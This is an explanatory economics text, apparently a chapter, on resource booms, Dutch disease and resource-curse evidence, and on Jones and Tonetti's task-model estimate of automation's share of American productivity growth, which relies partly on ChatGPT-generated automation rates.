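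This was a level effect, and only part of it lasted. Ore prices rose again around 1900. The U.S. Steel Corporation, formed in 1901, owned three-quarters of Minnesota's ore by 1907, and government investigators concluded that the company and a few other producers were fixing the price. Iron and steel exports stopped growing until 1908. Steelmakers' customers had received much of the early benefit through lower prices, but ore owners now kept more of the benefit as rent.

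The Mesabi ore was partly luck, but it was useful only because railways and lake ships could carry it hundreds of miles to the coal of Pennsylvania and furnace operators learned to smelt it. Better ore also accounted for some of what looked like better technology. Irwin cites Robert Allen's work on American blast furnaces, which had begun to use much less fuel. Ore from around Lake Superior contained less silica than ore from the eastern states, so it took less limestone and heat to melt. The switch to Lake Superior ore explained about half of the furnaces' productivity growth after the 1870s.

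Irwin also explains that the ore helped American manufacturers in particular because transport costs, and U.S. Steel's ownership of both mines and furnaces, kept nearly all of it in the country. Raw cotton, by contrast, was cheap to ship to mills abroad, so American mills had no special advantage from being near the fields, and the country never became a net exporter of cotton cloth. As shipping became cheaper in the twentieth century, more minerals could also be shipped affordably to foreign manufacturers. Wright thinks this, rather than exhausted mines, is why American exports had lost most of their extra resource content by 1940.

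Productivity in a mine can also change without new ore or new technology. Great Lakes iron mines had almost no foreign competition until the early 1980s, when Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less. Schmitz, in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that output per worker in the American and Canadian mines then doubled in a few years, after hardly changing in the previous decade. Most of the gain came from changes in work practices, such as reducing overstaffing and running machines for more of the day.

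### Shale oil and extraction technology

Shale is a recent example of rock that became a resource because people found a way to use it. Geologists had long known that American shale contained oil and gas, but its pores are so small and poorly connected that little flowed into an ordinary well. Drillers learned to turn a well sideways to follow the shale layer, then pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. American crude oil output more than doubled in the decade after 2008.

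In the 1989 figures that David and Wright used, the United States had 3 percent of the world's petroleum reserves. Those figures left out most shale oil, because nobody could then extract it at a profit. Even Wright and Czelusta, in a paper about how technology extends resources, wrote in 2004 that American oil was "drying up".

Shale oil came from investment and invention, so it does not count as a windfall under the definition used here. It is not purely a technology either, because the drilling method is nonrival but the shale is rival.

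Stuermer and Schwerhoff, in *Technological Change in Resource Extraction and endogenous Growth*, see the shale boom as the latest example of a pattern common to all non-renewable resources. For *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019) collected data on 65 of these resources going back to 1700. World extraction rose more than 6,000-fold, from 3.3 million tonnes a year in 1700 to 21 billion in 2015. Prices swung widely, but most showed no lasting rise after adjusting for inflation. Oil and gas have been more expensive since the 1970s, which Schwerhoff and Stuermer attribute to producers' control of those markets.

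They distinguish reserves, which companies can extract at a profit with current methods, from everything else in the Earth's crust. Copper reserves would last about 40 years at the current rate of extraction. All the copper in the crust would last more than 76 million years, though most of it is in rock that nobody can mine profitably today. Companies keep adding to copper reserves by inventing ways to use poorer ore.

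Each poorer grade of ore takes more research to open up, but there is also more metal in total at that grade. Suppose a mining company spends $1 billion on a method that opens up 10 million tonnes of copper. Research for the next grade down costs $2 billion and opens up 20 million tonnes, and for the one after that it costs $4 billion and opens up 40 million. Research costs $100 a tonne every time. In the model, the two effects cancel out, so prices stay flat while extraction keeps growing.

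This result is much more hopeful than the growth formula for a resource that runs down, in which depletion always slows growth. But extraction still does not drive growth in the model. Schwerhoff and Stuermer assume that each extraction method works only for one grade of ore and becomes useless once that grade is gone. Mining companies must therefore keep inventing just to keep extracting, whereas manufacturers can keep using all earlier inventions.

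That assumption seems too strict, because some methods work in many places and on more than one kind of deposit. Wright and Czelusta describe a chemical process that revived American copper mining in the 1980s and 1990s, partly by recovering metal from earlier miners' waste. They expected the process to spread around the world. American mining engineers had taken their knowledge abroad long before that, and more than a quarter of those counted in 1917 had worked in other countries. If extraction methods can spread, mining may contribute more to growth than the model allows.

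The geological assumption could be wrong in the other direction. Schwerhoff and Stuermer describe their rule, that poorer grades always contain more metal, as a local approximation. The underlying theory is that metals follow a log-normal distribution, in which the amount of metal rises only up to a point as the grade falls. Wright and Czelusta report that many specialists believe the rule for copper, but that the evidence may be biased because geologists know most about the deposits that were worth studying. The model also leaves out the environmental costs of extraction, which tend to increase as miners dig up more rock for each tonne of metal.

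### What geology still decides

Some writers sum up this history by saying that resources are made rather than found. David and Wright call resource abundance "socially constructed". A strong version of this claim would mean that any country with enough engineers could have plenty of minerals.

Wright and Czelusta's own data suggest that technology alone does not explain mineral abundance. Their chart shows World Bank estimates of the value of underground resources per person in 1994. Japan, South Korea, France, Switzerland and Belgium are near the bottom, with less than $90 a person, although none of them lacked engineers or money. Norway, Canada and Australia are near the top, as Wright and Czelusta point out, but so are Venezuela and Trinidad and Tobago. Saudi Arabia was so far ahead that they left it off the chart. Technology can explain why Australia found its iron ore in the 1960s and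 not the 1930s, but not why Saudi Arabia has so much more oil than Switzerland.

Extraction costs also depend on geology. The Mesabi ore was cheap because it was shallow, and Chile's copper was so rich that the country could compete with simpler methods for much of the nineteenth century. When technology makes poorer deposits usable, the owners of better deposits still earn rent. For example, the Persian Gulf still has the cheapest oil even though engineers in Texas can increase the world's supply.

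Individual deposits run out, but American copper output kept growing, partly because the country was large enough for production to move from Michigan to richer deposits in the West. A Stanford University article on David and Wright's work describes a similar limit on the benefits of exploration, quoting their finding that searching a region brings increasing returns "not forever but for a period".

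A weaker version of the claim holds up well. Geology determines what is in the ground and how hard it is to reach, while knowledge and investment determine how much of it people can use. Before 1914, knowledge and investment explain most of the United States' lead over Latin America and Australia, but rather less of its lead over Europe. Maddison's distinction between natural advantages and technical achievements therefore works poorly for the United States, because the engineering expertise that opened the copper mines was itself a technical achievement. The distinction may also work poorly for Australia, which had far more iron ore than people knew at the time.

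## What happens to economies after resource booms

Cheap iron ore helped American manufacturers before the First World War, but a gas boom seemed to hurt Dutch manufacturers half a century later. After drillers found a huge gas field at Groningen in 1959, gas exports grew and Dutch factories lost business. By 1977 journalists were calling the problem "Dutch disease".

Economists have since debated a broader claim, known as the resource curse, that abundant resources slow a country's growth or worsen its governance. Growth theory implies that a windfall raises output for a while, but if the curse is real, a windfall could eventually leave a country poorer than if it had found nothing.

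### How a boom squeezes other exporters

The standard explanation of Dutch disease comes from Corden and Neary's *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982). Their model economy produces energy, manufactured goods and services. Energy and manufactured goods sell at world prices, which a small country can't influence. Services such as restaurant meals and building work have to be produced locally, so their price depends on local demand.

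When energy becomes more profitable, energy companies offer higher wages and hire workers away from factories and service firms. Corden and Neary call this the resource movement effect. The effect is small if the energy industry employs few people, as the oil and gas industry usually does.

The spending effect is then more important. People and governments spend the new energy income on imports and services. Extra imports don't raise world prices, but restaurants and builders need more staff to meet the extra demand, so wages and the price of services rise.

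Suppose a factory sells shoes abroad for $50 a pair and spends $10 a pair on materials. Each worker makes 10 pairs a week, so the factory has $400 a week per worker to cover wages and profit. It can survive if weekly wages are $380. If restaurants and builders bid wages up to $430, it loses $30 a week on each worker, and it can't raise its price because foreign customers would buy their shoes elsewhere.

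Economists call the rise in the price of services relative to traded goods a real appreciation. It can happen through a stronger currency, or through higher local wages and prices if the exchange rate is fixed.

In Corden and Neary's basic model, manufacturing always shrinks, but the country as a whole gains. It exports gas and imports shoes, and can afford more shoes and restaurant meals than before. Workers may not gain, since wages may fall behind the price of services. Manufacturing doesn't have to shrink in their other versions of the model, where capital as well as labour can move between industries.

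Dutch disease slows long-run growth only if factories benefit the economy in a way that the expanding industries don't. In *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, Sachs and Warner (1997) suggest that this benefit is learning. Following the economist Kiminori Matsuyama, they assume that manufacturers become more productive with practice and that other firms learn from them for free. Firms ignore this benefit to others when they lay off workers, so the country loses more knowledge than it should.

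Suppose a boom raises output by 10 percent, but the loss of learning reduces growth from 2 percent a year to 1.8 percent. After about half a century, output will be no higher than it would have been without the boom. Even if growth later recovers, output can remain permanently below the path it would have followed otherwise.

Sachs and Warner admit that the evidence that manufacturing produces more learning than other industries is "somewhat speculative". The history of American mining counts against the idea, since mining companies and their engineers also learned a great deal.

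An invention can hurt a country's other exporters, including its factories, in the same way as a resource windfall. The boom in Corden and Neary's main example is an improvement in energy technology, and they say their analysis also applies to advanced industries that displaced older ones in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland. A gas field, however, eventually runs out, and the country then needs those other exporters again.

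### When the state needs its taxpayers less

A government that depends on taxes has a reason to help businesses grow, because it collects part of what they earn. Taxpayers also have some power to demand courts, roads and schools in return. A government funded by oil rents has less need for productive businesses or satisfied taxpayers.

Governments seem to tax less when they have resource income. *The "Resource Curse"* (Clase, 2026), an article about research at Princeton University, reports that each 1 percent of GDP earned from resources is associated with tax revenue about 0.2 percentage points lower as a share of GDP. At that rate, a country that earned 30 percent of its GDP from oil would collect about 6 percent of GDP less in taxes.

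Princeton researchers Nusrat Molla, Simon Levin and Elke Weber built a mathematical model in which extraction weakens public institutions, which then invest less of the proceeds in schools and infrastructure. Other industries struggle as a result, and the region becomes more dependent on extraction. In the model, a temporary fall in commodity prices can push a diversified region into this trap, and it may stay there after prices recover. Regions with better education and stronger communities before extraction are more likely to escape. The model shows how such a trap could work but doesn't estimate how many countries are in one.

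Resource windfalls could also strengthen government. Alexeev (2012), in *The Oil Curse*, points out that some poor states can barely collect taxes. Oil money could pay for better courts and administration there without burdening private firms.

### The evidence for a curse

Sachs and Warner's study, which first appeared in 1995, convinced many economists that the curse was real. They compared countries' growth between 1970 and 1990 with the ratio of farm, mineral and fuel exports to GDP in 1970. A country whose ratio was 16 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher grew 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly. Their lowest estimate was 0.62 points. Over twenty years, the first figure would leave output per working-age person about 26 percent lower than otherwise, and the second about 12 percent lower.

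The pattern remained when Sachs and Warner allowed for investment, openness to trade, the rule of law and changes in export prices. It also held in the 1970s, when commodity prices were rising, and leaving out 11 oil exporters made almost no difference.

A more recent estimate by Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, covers 113 countries from 1970 to 2024. Where fuels and minerals made up half of exports, growth was 0.9 percentage points a year lower than in a country without resources. Frankel puts the cumulative loss at 49 percent, roughly the sum of the yearly losses. With compounding, the country would end up about 38 percent below where it would otherwise have been.

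### Why resource dependence can mislead

A high ratio of resource exports to GDP may be a result of slow growth. Suppose two countries each export $400 of copper per person. One has many other industries and a GDP of $8,000 per person, so copper exports are 5 percent of its GDP. In the other, civil war has ruined the industries other than mining, leaving a GDP of $1,000 per person and a copper share of 40 percent. The second country would count as eight times as rich in resources by Sachs and Warner's measure.

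In *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised*, Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) distinguish resource dependence, the share of the economy that resources make up, from resource abundance, the amount of resources a country has. The working-paper version reports that dependence had no effect on growth once they allowed for its causes, and that abundance had a positive effect.

Their measure of abundance has a similar problem, however. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, object that the World Bank calculated the value of underground resources from current rents. A well-run country that explores and extracts more will therefore appear to have more in the ground, as the United States did in 1913. They also found a data error and weaknesses in the statistical method. Their criticism undermines the evidence that resources help growth, but it doesn't make dependence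 a good measure of resource wealth.

In *The Elusive Curse of Oil*, Alexeev and Conrad (2009) compared countries' income levels in 2000 rather than their growth over a chosen period, because countries that are rich today must have grown more over the long run than those that are poor. They found that countries with more oil were richer than otherwise similar countries with less.

Growth rates measured from 1970 don't capture this because several oil states were already rich by then. In 1960, GDP per person was about $29,000 in Kuwait and $33,000 in Qatar, compared with $11,000 in the United States, all in 1990 dollars. A mature oil producer can also grow slowly without any harm to its other industries. If oil makes up half of GDP and stays constant while everything else grows by 4 percent, GDP grows by only 2 percent. This can't fully explain Sachs and Warner's result, though, because they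 found manufacturing and services also grew more slowly in resource-dependent countries.

Early wealth also distorts studies of government. In 1970, Kuwait's GDP per person was more than three times France's. In 1998, it scored 1.16 for rule of law on an international index, somewhat below France's 1.44. Most of Kuwait's wealth came from oil, so it is more informative to compare its institutions with what they would have been like without oil than with those researchers might expect in such a rich country. The second comparison would lead them to conclude that oil severely damaged Kuwait's institutions.

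When Alexeev and Conrad replaced each country's actual 1970 GDP with the GDP they would expect from its latitude and region, oil's apparent harm to the rule of law almost disappeared. Kuwait still scored far below France on government effectiveness, so oil may have made Kuwait rich without bringing the competent administration that rich countries usually have.

### How institutions could decide the outcome

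*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) argues that resources help some countries and harm others. In its model, entrepreneurs choose between producing goods and "grabbing", which means putting all their effort into capturing resource rents. Their choice depends on how much more rent a grabber gets than a producer.

Suppose ten entrepreneurs each earn $8 million from production and share $20 million of rent equally, so each has $10 million. One who stops producing to grab rent gives up the $8 million, so grabbing pays only if it brings in more than $10 million, or five times a producer's share of the rent. If the rent rises to $80 million, each producer has $16 million, and grabbing pays if it brings in more than twice a producer's share of the rent. A larger windfall therefore requires stronger laws and less corruption to keep people producing.

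Once some entrepreneurs become grabbers, the remaining producers sell and earn less, which encourages more of them to switch. In the model, the lost production outweighs the additional rent, so a larger windfall makes the country poorer.

Mehlum and colleagues studied 42 countries where resource exports exceeded 10 percent of GDP. Among the half with weaker institutions, countries with a resource share 10 percentage points higher grew about 0.85 percentage points a year more slowly on average between 1965 and 1990. Among the half with stronger institutions, the difference was only 0.09 points and could easily have been due to chance.

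The evidence is weaker than the theory. The half of the sample with stronger institutions included Venezuela, Gabon and Cameroon as well as Norway, and the 42 countries did not include Botswana, one of the paper's main success stories. Sorting countries by institutions also doesn't solve the problem with measuring resource dependence, since a badly governed country may export little besides minerals for reasons unrelated to its mines.

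### Before and after the oil

Following the same countries over time gives better evidence. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Brock Smith (2013) studied 17 countries that became major resource producers after 1950. Sixteen went from producing less than one barrel of oil and gas per person a year to more than ten, and the other, Botswana, began mining diamonds. Smith compared their growth before and after they became major producers with growth in countries in the same region that remained resource-poor.

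GDP per person in new resource producers rose by about 36 percent relative to the comparison countries. Most of the gain came in the first ten years, and the two groups then grew at roughly the same rate until year 30. This is the level effect that growth theory predicts. Schooling also improved and fewer infants died, but the new producers made less progress towards democracy than other countries.

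The gains were concentrated outside the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries. Discoveries made little difference to Denmark, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom, whose economies were already large. Smith notes that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that only countries with good institutions benefit.

Daw (2024), in *Natural resources and development*, seems to disagree with Smith. Using data on 130 countries from 1990 to 2019, Daw found that resource rents mainly benefited countries with very high incomes. But Daw grouped countries by their income during or after the boom years, and some of those with very high incomes were rich because of oil. Smith grouped countries by OECD membership, and few of the new oil states had joined the OECD.

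Countries also varied widely around Smith's average. For each country, Smith built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of resource-poor neighbours that had followed a similar path before the boom. Botswana, Equatorial Guinea, Nigeria, Oman and the Republic of Congo did much better than their synthetic controls, while Algeria, New Zealand and Yemen did worse.

The study provides no evidence about Venezuela or Saudi Arabia, which were already producing a lot of oil in 1950. It also concerns new production, not higher prices. Smith cites Paul Collier and Benedikt Goderis, who found that higher prices for resource exports eventually reduced growth. Both results could be right. A new oil field keeps producing for decades, but a price boom can end within a few years and leave a government with projects it can no longer afford.

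In *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (2018), Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston looked for Dutch disease within the United States. They used census records of individual factories to compare counties with different amounts of oil and gas through the booms and busts between 1969 and 2014. Wages rose in oil counties during booms, as Corden and Neary would expect, but manufacturing grew too. Many factories supplied the drillers or sold to local customers, but those that sold to distant markets and had no connection with oil shrank.

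Counties are easier to compare than countries because they have the same laws and national government. They also share a currency, so the study can't detect harm from a stronger dollar, which would affect factories in Ohio as much as those in Texas.

### Norway, Botswana and Nigeria

Norway was already a rich country when it found oil in 1969, with well-trained officials and many other industries. Its government taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. This limits the spending effect, because money invested in foreign shares does not bid up Norwegian builders' wages. The government aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year, which essentially follows Hartwick's rule of investing all resource rents.

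At the end of 2024 the fund held almost 20 trillion kroner, or about 3.5 million kroner (over $300,000) for each Norwegian. This helps explain why Smith found so little effect on Norway, because returns on foreign shares are part of a country's national income but not of its GDP.

Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, with a GDP of under $100 per person. Diamond mining began at Orapa in 1971, and by 2022 GDP per person was over $7,000, though inflation accounts for some of the increase. Mehlum and colleagues report that diamonds had come to provide 40 percent of GDP, and that Botswana had the world's fastest growth after 1965. They credit its institutions for this growth, citing Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, and note that it had the best score in Africa on a corruption index.

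Nigeria is the usual example of failure. Its oil revenue rose from $33 per person in 1965 to $325 in 2000, while income per person stayed at around $1,100 (van der Ploeg, 2011, *Natural Resources: Curse or Blessing?*). Yet Nigeria outperformed its synthetic control in Smith's study. Its resource-poor neighbours also did badly, and Smith's data run to 2008, after several years of strong growth. Nigeria clearly wasted an opportunity, but it would not necessarily have been richer without oil.

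### How synthetic ammonia ended Chile's nitrate boom

The value of a windfall depends on what other people invent, so good management can't always protect it. In the late nineteenth century, the Atacama Desert had the world's only large deposits of sodium nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser and armies needed for explosives. Chile took the richest deposits from Peru and Bolivia in a war that began in 1879. For the next few decades, nitrate made up most of Chile's exports, and taxes on those nitrate exports supplied roughly half of the government's revenue.

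The German chemist Fritz Haber showed in 1909 how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the engineer Carl Bosch turned the method into an industrial process. A factory at Oppau began production in 1913. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate during the First World War, the German government paid for much larger plants. Other countries built their own after the war.

Chile's share of the world's commercial nitrogen supply fell from more than half before the First World War to roughly a tenth by the mid-1930s. The Great Depression made the collapse worse by cutting demand for copper as well, and the League of Nations found that no country's trade had suffered more than Chile's.

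The invention of synthetic nitrogen fertiliser ruined Chile's treasury even though the desert still held plenty of nitrate. If a ton of nitrate sells for $50 and costs $30 to mine and ship, its rent is $20. A factory that can sell the same nitrogen for $30 eliminates that rent. The invention also made fertiliser cheaper for farmers everywhere, and kept doing so as more factories adopted it.

Botswana may now face a milder version of the same problem. Competition from diamonds grown cheaply in laboratories was one reason diamond sales fell and Botswana's economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2024.

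### Whether the United States has a resource curse

Economists have usually applied the idea of a resource curse to small or poor countries. Krugman asked in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?* (March 2026) whether success in extracting oil and gas was now hurting the United States.

According to Frankel, Krugman roughly calculates that the fracking boom since 2010 has left American manufacturing about 10 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, with about 1.3 million fewer jobs. Manufacturing employment has risen a little since 2010, so the estimate refers to jobs that were never created. The reasoning, as with Dutch gas, is that if the country imports less oil and its overall trade balance doesn't change, the dollar must strengthen until Americans import more of other goods or export less of them.

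Krugman is particularly concerned about renewable energy. Makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars have been cutting costs quickly, but Frankel agrees that much of the recent progress has been in China rather than the United States. Frankel also accepts that oil money may influence American politics through campaign contributions.

Frankel nevertheless doubts that this is a curse. Oil, gas and farming also benefit from learning and new technology, and productivity growth in American mines and farms did not prevent factories from becoming more productive. Australia, Norway and Chile have had similar experiences. Frankel thinks the rule of law, free trade and support for research can help all these industries grow together.

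The two economists could both be right about the facts. Corden and Neary would expect manufacturing to shrink after any large boom, and this makes a country poorer only if it would have learned more from the lost factories than it did from the new wells. That loss is harder to argue for the United States, where shale drilling was a major invention, than for a country that hires foreign companies to pump its oil. The argument is stronger for batteries and solar panels, whose costs have been falling fast as producers gain experience. But federal policy has also favoured fossil fuels over renewables, so a slowdown in those industries would not be proof of Dutch disease.

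### Booms raise income more than productivity

New resource production usually raises income, but there is little evidence that it makes the rest of the economy more productive. In Alexeev and Conrad's estimates, a country where oil output was worth 10 percent of GDP was about 13 to 16 percent richer than a similar country without oil. If oil added its own value to an otherwise unchanged economy, GDP would be about 11 percent higher. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 13 to 16 percent from 11 percent, so they are consistent with oil neither helping nor harming other industries.

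In resource-rich countries, output per person outside the resource industries generally grew no faster during recent commodity booms than before, even though governments had huge sums to invest. Some Gulf states used oil money to bring in large numbers of foreign workers, which made their economies much bigger but did little to raise productivity.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is harder to measure across countries, partly because conventional estimates mix it with resource use. Allcott and Keniston measured it directly in American factories. They found no effect of oil booms on TFP, even among the manufacturers that shrank during the booms, and so no sign of the lost learning that would cause Dutch disease to slow growth.

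The main exceptions are places where people had to invent something to reach the resource, as American copper miners and shale drillers did.

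## How much past productivity growth came from automation

Automation, like shale drilling, needs both an invention and equipment. Somebody has to design a robot that can weld car bodies, and a carmaker then has to buy and install the robots. In growth accounting, the robots count as capital, and any extra output beyond their cost counts as growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

Neither entry measures automation on its own. Capital also includes new offices and warehouses, which don't take over anybody's work, and TFP also rises when managers organise factories better. To estimate how much growth came from automation, economists need a model that tracks which work is done by people and which by machines.

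### Tasks and weak links

In a task model, making a product means completing a list of tasks. A farm, for example, has to till the soil, plant seed and harvest the crop. Each task can use labour or capital, and the farmer picks whichever is cheaper. Within a task, the two are perfect substitutes, because a field tilled by tractor is as good as one tilled by hand.

The tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another. Tilling the soil twice as well doesn't make up for leaving half the crop in the field. A weak link is an essential task that more of the other tasks cannot replace. In 1986 a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however well its other parts worked.

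The usual formula for combining tasks is

Y = Z·[a₁·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that the firm completes, with weights a₁ and a₂ that add up to one. Z covers improvements that are not specific to one task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task that the firm completes in huge amounts adds almost nothing to the sum in brackets, and the scarcest tasks determine output.

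The table shows how much output rises in an economy with two equally important tasks when only one of them improves.

| Improvement in one of two tasks | Gain in output, σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 41 percent | 33 percent | 25 percent |
| Ten times as much | 216 percent | 82 percent | 34 percent |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 percent | 35 percent |

With σ at 0.3, nearly all the possible gain comes from the first few doublings. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

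Weak links also affect how income is divided. When machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheaper and firms spend a smaller share of their budgets on them. This seems to have happened with computers. Information technology's share of American business income was about 3.7 percent before the dot-com boom and 4.3 percent at its peak, but only about 3.0 percent in recent years, even though firms now have vastly more computing power. This is good evidence that σ is below one, but it doesn't show how far below.

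### Why switching to a machine gains nothing at first

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti use a task model to estimate how much of American total factor productivity growth came from automation. They first find that switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch.

Suppose a warehouse pays a worker $25 an hour to pack boxes. A machine that does the same work costs $40 an hour, so the warehouse keeps the worker. Engineers gradually improve the machine until it costs $25 an hour, and the warehouse switches. At that point, the warehouse packs the same number of boxes for the same money as before.

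The gain comes afterwards, because automation has moved the task from an input that improves slowly to one that improves quickly. If the machine keeps improving by 4 percent a year and the worker would not have improved at all, the same packing costs about $17 after ten years instead of $25.

The result holds only if costs change smoothly. If a new machine costs half as much as the worker when it arrives, the warehouse saves money on the first day.

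With no gain from the switch itself, TFP growth is a weighted average of how fast machines and people improve at their own tasks, plus other improvements:

TFP growth = z + sK·m + sL·h

Here m is the rate at which machines get better at the tasks they do, h is the same rate for people, and z is the growth of Z. The weights are capital's and labour's shares of income. Since sL equals 1 − sK,

TFP growth = (z + h) + sK·(m − h)

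The first term is the growth an economy would have if machines improved no faster than people. The second is the extra growth from machines improving faster than people, which is proportional to capital's share of income.

How much growth came from automation depends on what counts as automation. The answer is zero if only the moment a task switches from labor to machines counts, and large if all the later improvement in machines counts too. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth came from new firms. New firms account for almost all growth if every company founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little if Apple and Google were new only in their first year.

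### Estimating how fast machines improve

Jones and Tonetti took output, TFP and income shares from official statistics covering the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. They inferred z, h and m, which no statistical office publishes.

The estimate starts with labour's efficiency, which is output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. In the private business sector it grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from automation. When a machine takes over a task, the same workforce has fewer tasks left to do, so more people can work on each weak link.

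If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and those tasks used an average amount of labour, automation raises labour's efficiency by x/(1−σ) a year. Jones and Tonetti estimated x at 1.7 percent a year and set σ at 0.3, so automation contributed 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.3 leaves −0.1 for z + h.

TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the second term in the formula must have contributed 1.3 points. Dividing those 1.3 points by capital's average income share of 0.35 gives m − h, which means that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, after allowing for rounding.

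Official TFP figures already count extra schooling as an increase in labour, so the small improvement in people excludes what they gained from spending many more years at school. It covers only how much better a given graduate has become at a given task without a machine. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates would invert a matrix by hand much better than those of 1950.

Capital's efficiency, measured in the same way as labour's, fell by 1.0 percent a year. Machines improved, but firms spread their capital over more and more tasks, and the drop in capital per task outweighed the improvement.

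### The choice of tasks and the ChatGPT estimates

The calculation depends on which tasks firms automated. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, these tasks used at least as much labour as the tasks people kept. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, arithmetic takes a lot of labour because people are slow at it, but machines took it over early. If the assumption holds, 3.6 points is a minimum.

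The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested it. Firms might also automate a task because it is simple and repetitive, even if it takes up little of anyone's time.

To estimate x, Jones and Tonetti needed a history of automation covering hundreds of tasks. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes a report on them. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it, at least in principle. They then asked what percentage of each task firms had automated in each decade, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

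According to these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in the private business sector in 1950. With 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year, machines would have been doing about four-fifths of all tasks by 2023. Yet labour still received 58 percent of income that year, as one would expect if the tasks left to people are weak links.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In this scenario, machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did, and people and everything else improved as they did in reality.

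In this imaginary economy, where automation is frozen, machines become extremely good at a third of the tasks. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with 42 percent in reality. Machines' faster improvement adds to growth only in proportion to that share, so it soon adds very little. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent. From 1950 to 2023, TFP would have risen by only about 12 percent, instead of reaching about 2.4 times its 1950 level.

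| Sector | Year of freeze | TFP growth, percent a year | Remaining tasks automated, percent a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87 |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28 |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
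| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50 |

The loss is larger for the whole private business sector than for any of its parts, mainly because most of the industry figures start in 1987, which leaves less time for the frozen economy to fall behind. The figures for agriculture also start in 1950, but its loss is smaller because capital earned a larger share of its income to begin with and machines' lead over people was smaller.

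Computer manufacturing had by far the fastest TFP growth but would have lost the smallest share of that growth without automation. As much as 9.0 of its 12.8 points came from z + h, which includes better product designs. Computer makers apparently became more productive mainly in ways other than automating their own factories. But their products improved machines in every other industry, so automation there depended on inventions other than automation itself.

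The frozen economy is also hard to take literally. If firms had been unable to automate new tasks, engineers would have worked on something else, perhaps tools that made people better at the tasks they kept. Sceptics of the coal argument made the same point about a Britain without coal. Jones and Tonetti accept that research would have shifted, and treat the calculation as a way of accounting for what happened.

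The 87 percent also refers only to TFP, so it leaves out the capital deepening that comes from buying the machines.

### How firm the 87 percent is

The estimate has changed a lot between versions. Jones and Tonetti's slides of 9 January 2026 put the loss at 134 percent, implying that TFP would have fallen without further automation. Their draft of 15 January put it at "essentially all" TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February, reports "around half", which is closer to their results for individual industries. The 87 percent figure comes from their draft of 29 March.

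The estimate fell from 134 to 87 percent because Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 in the January slides to 0.3 in the March draft. The estimated rates of automation are the same in both. The March draft still gives 134 percent when σ is 0.5, and 57 percent when it is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because a survey of earlier research found that value for the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. That elasticity should be higher than σ, since firms can also respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7.

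They may have lowered σ again since then. Bayesian Investor's July blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes the model with an elasticity of 0.2. The results for other values suggest that this would reduce the loss to roughly 70 percent if nothing else changed.

The estimates of x matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, z + h rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, and machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Automation could then account for no more than about 3 percent of TFP growth under this method, instead of nearly all of it. Starting from a third of tasks in 1950, the halved rate would mean that machines were doing about 64 percent of tasks by 2023 instead of about 80 percent. Even a careful historian would find it hard to determine which figure is right, and ChatGPT is less equipped to do so.

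The assumption about labour costs is just as important. If firms automated tasks that used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, the effect on the calculation would be the same as halving x.

ChatGPT's estimates may be too high. It was told not to neglect tasks that machines have fully taken over, which could have filled the list with well-known cases of automation. The result also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If "assemble the engine" counts as one task, automating it matters much less than if it counts as ten. The published instructions for the car industry also include a question about the fraction of farms that had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture version.

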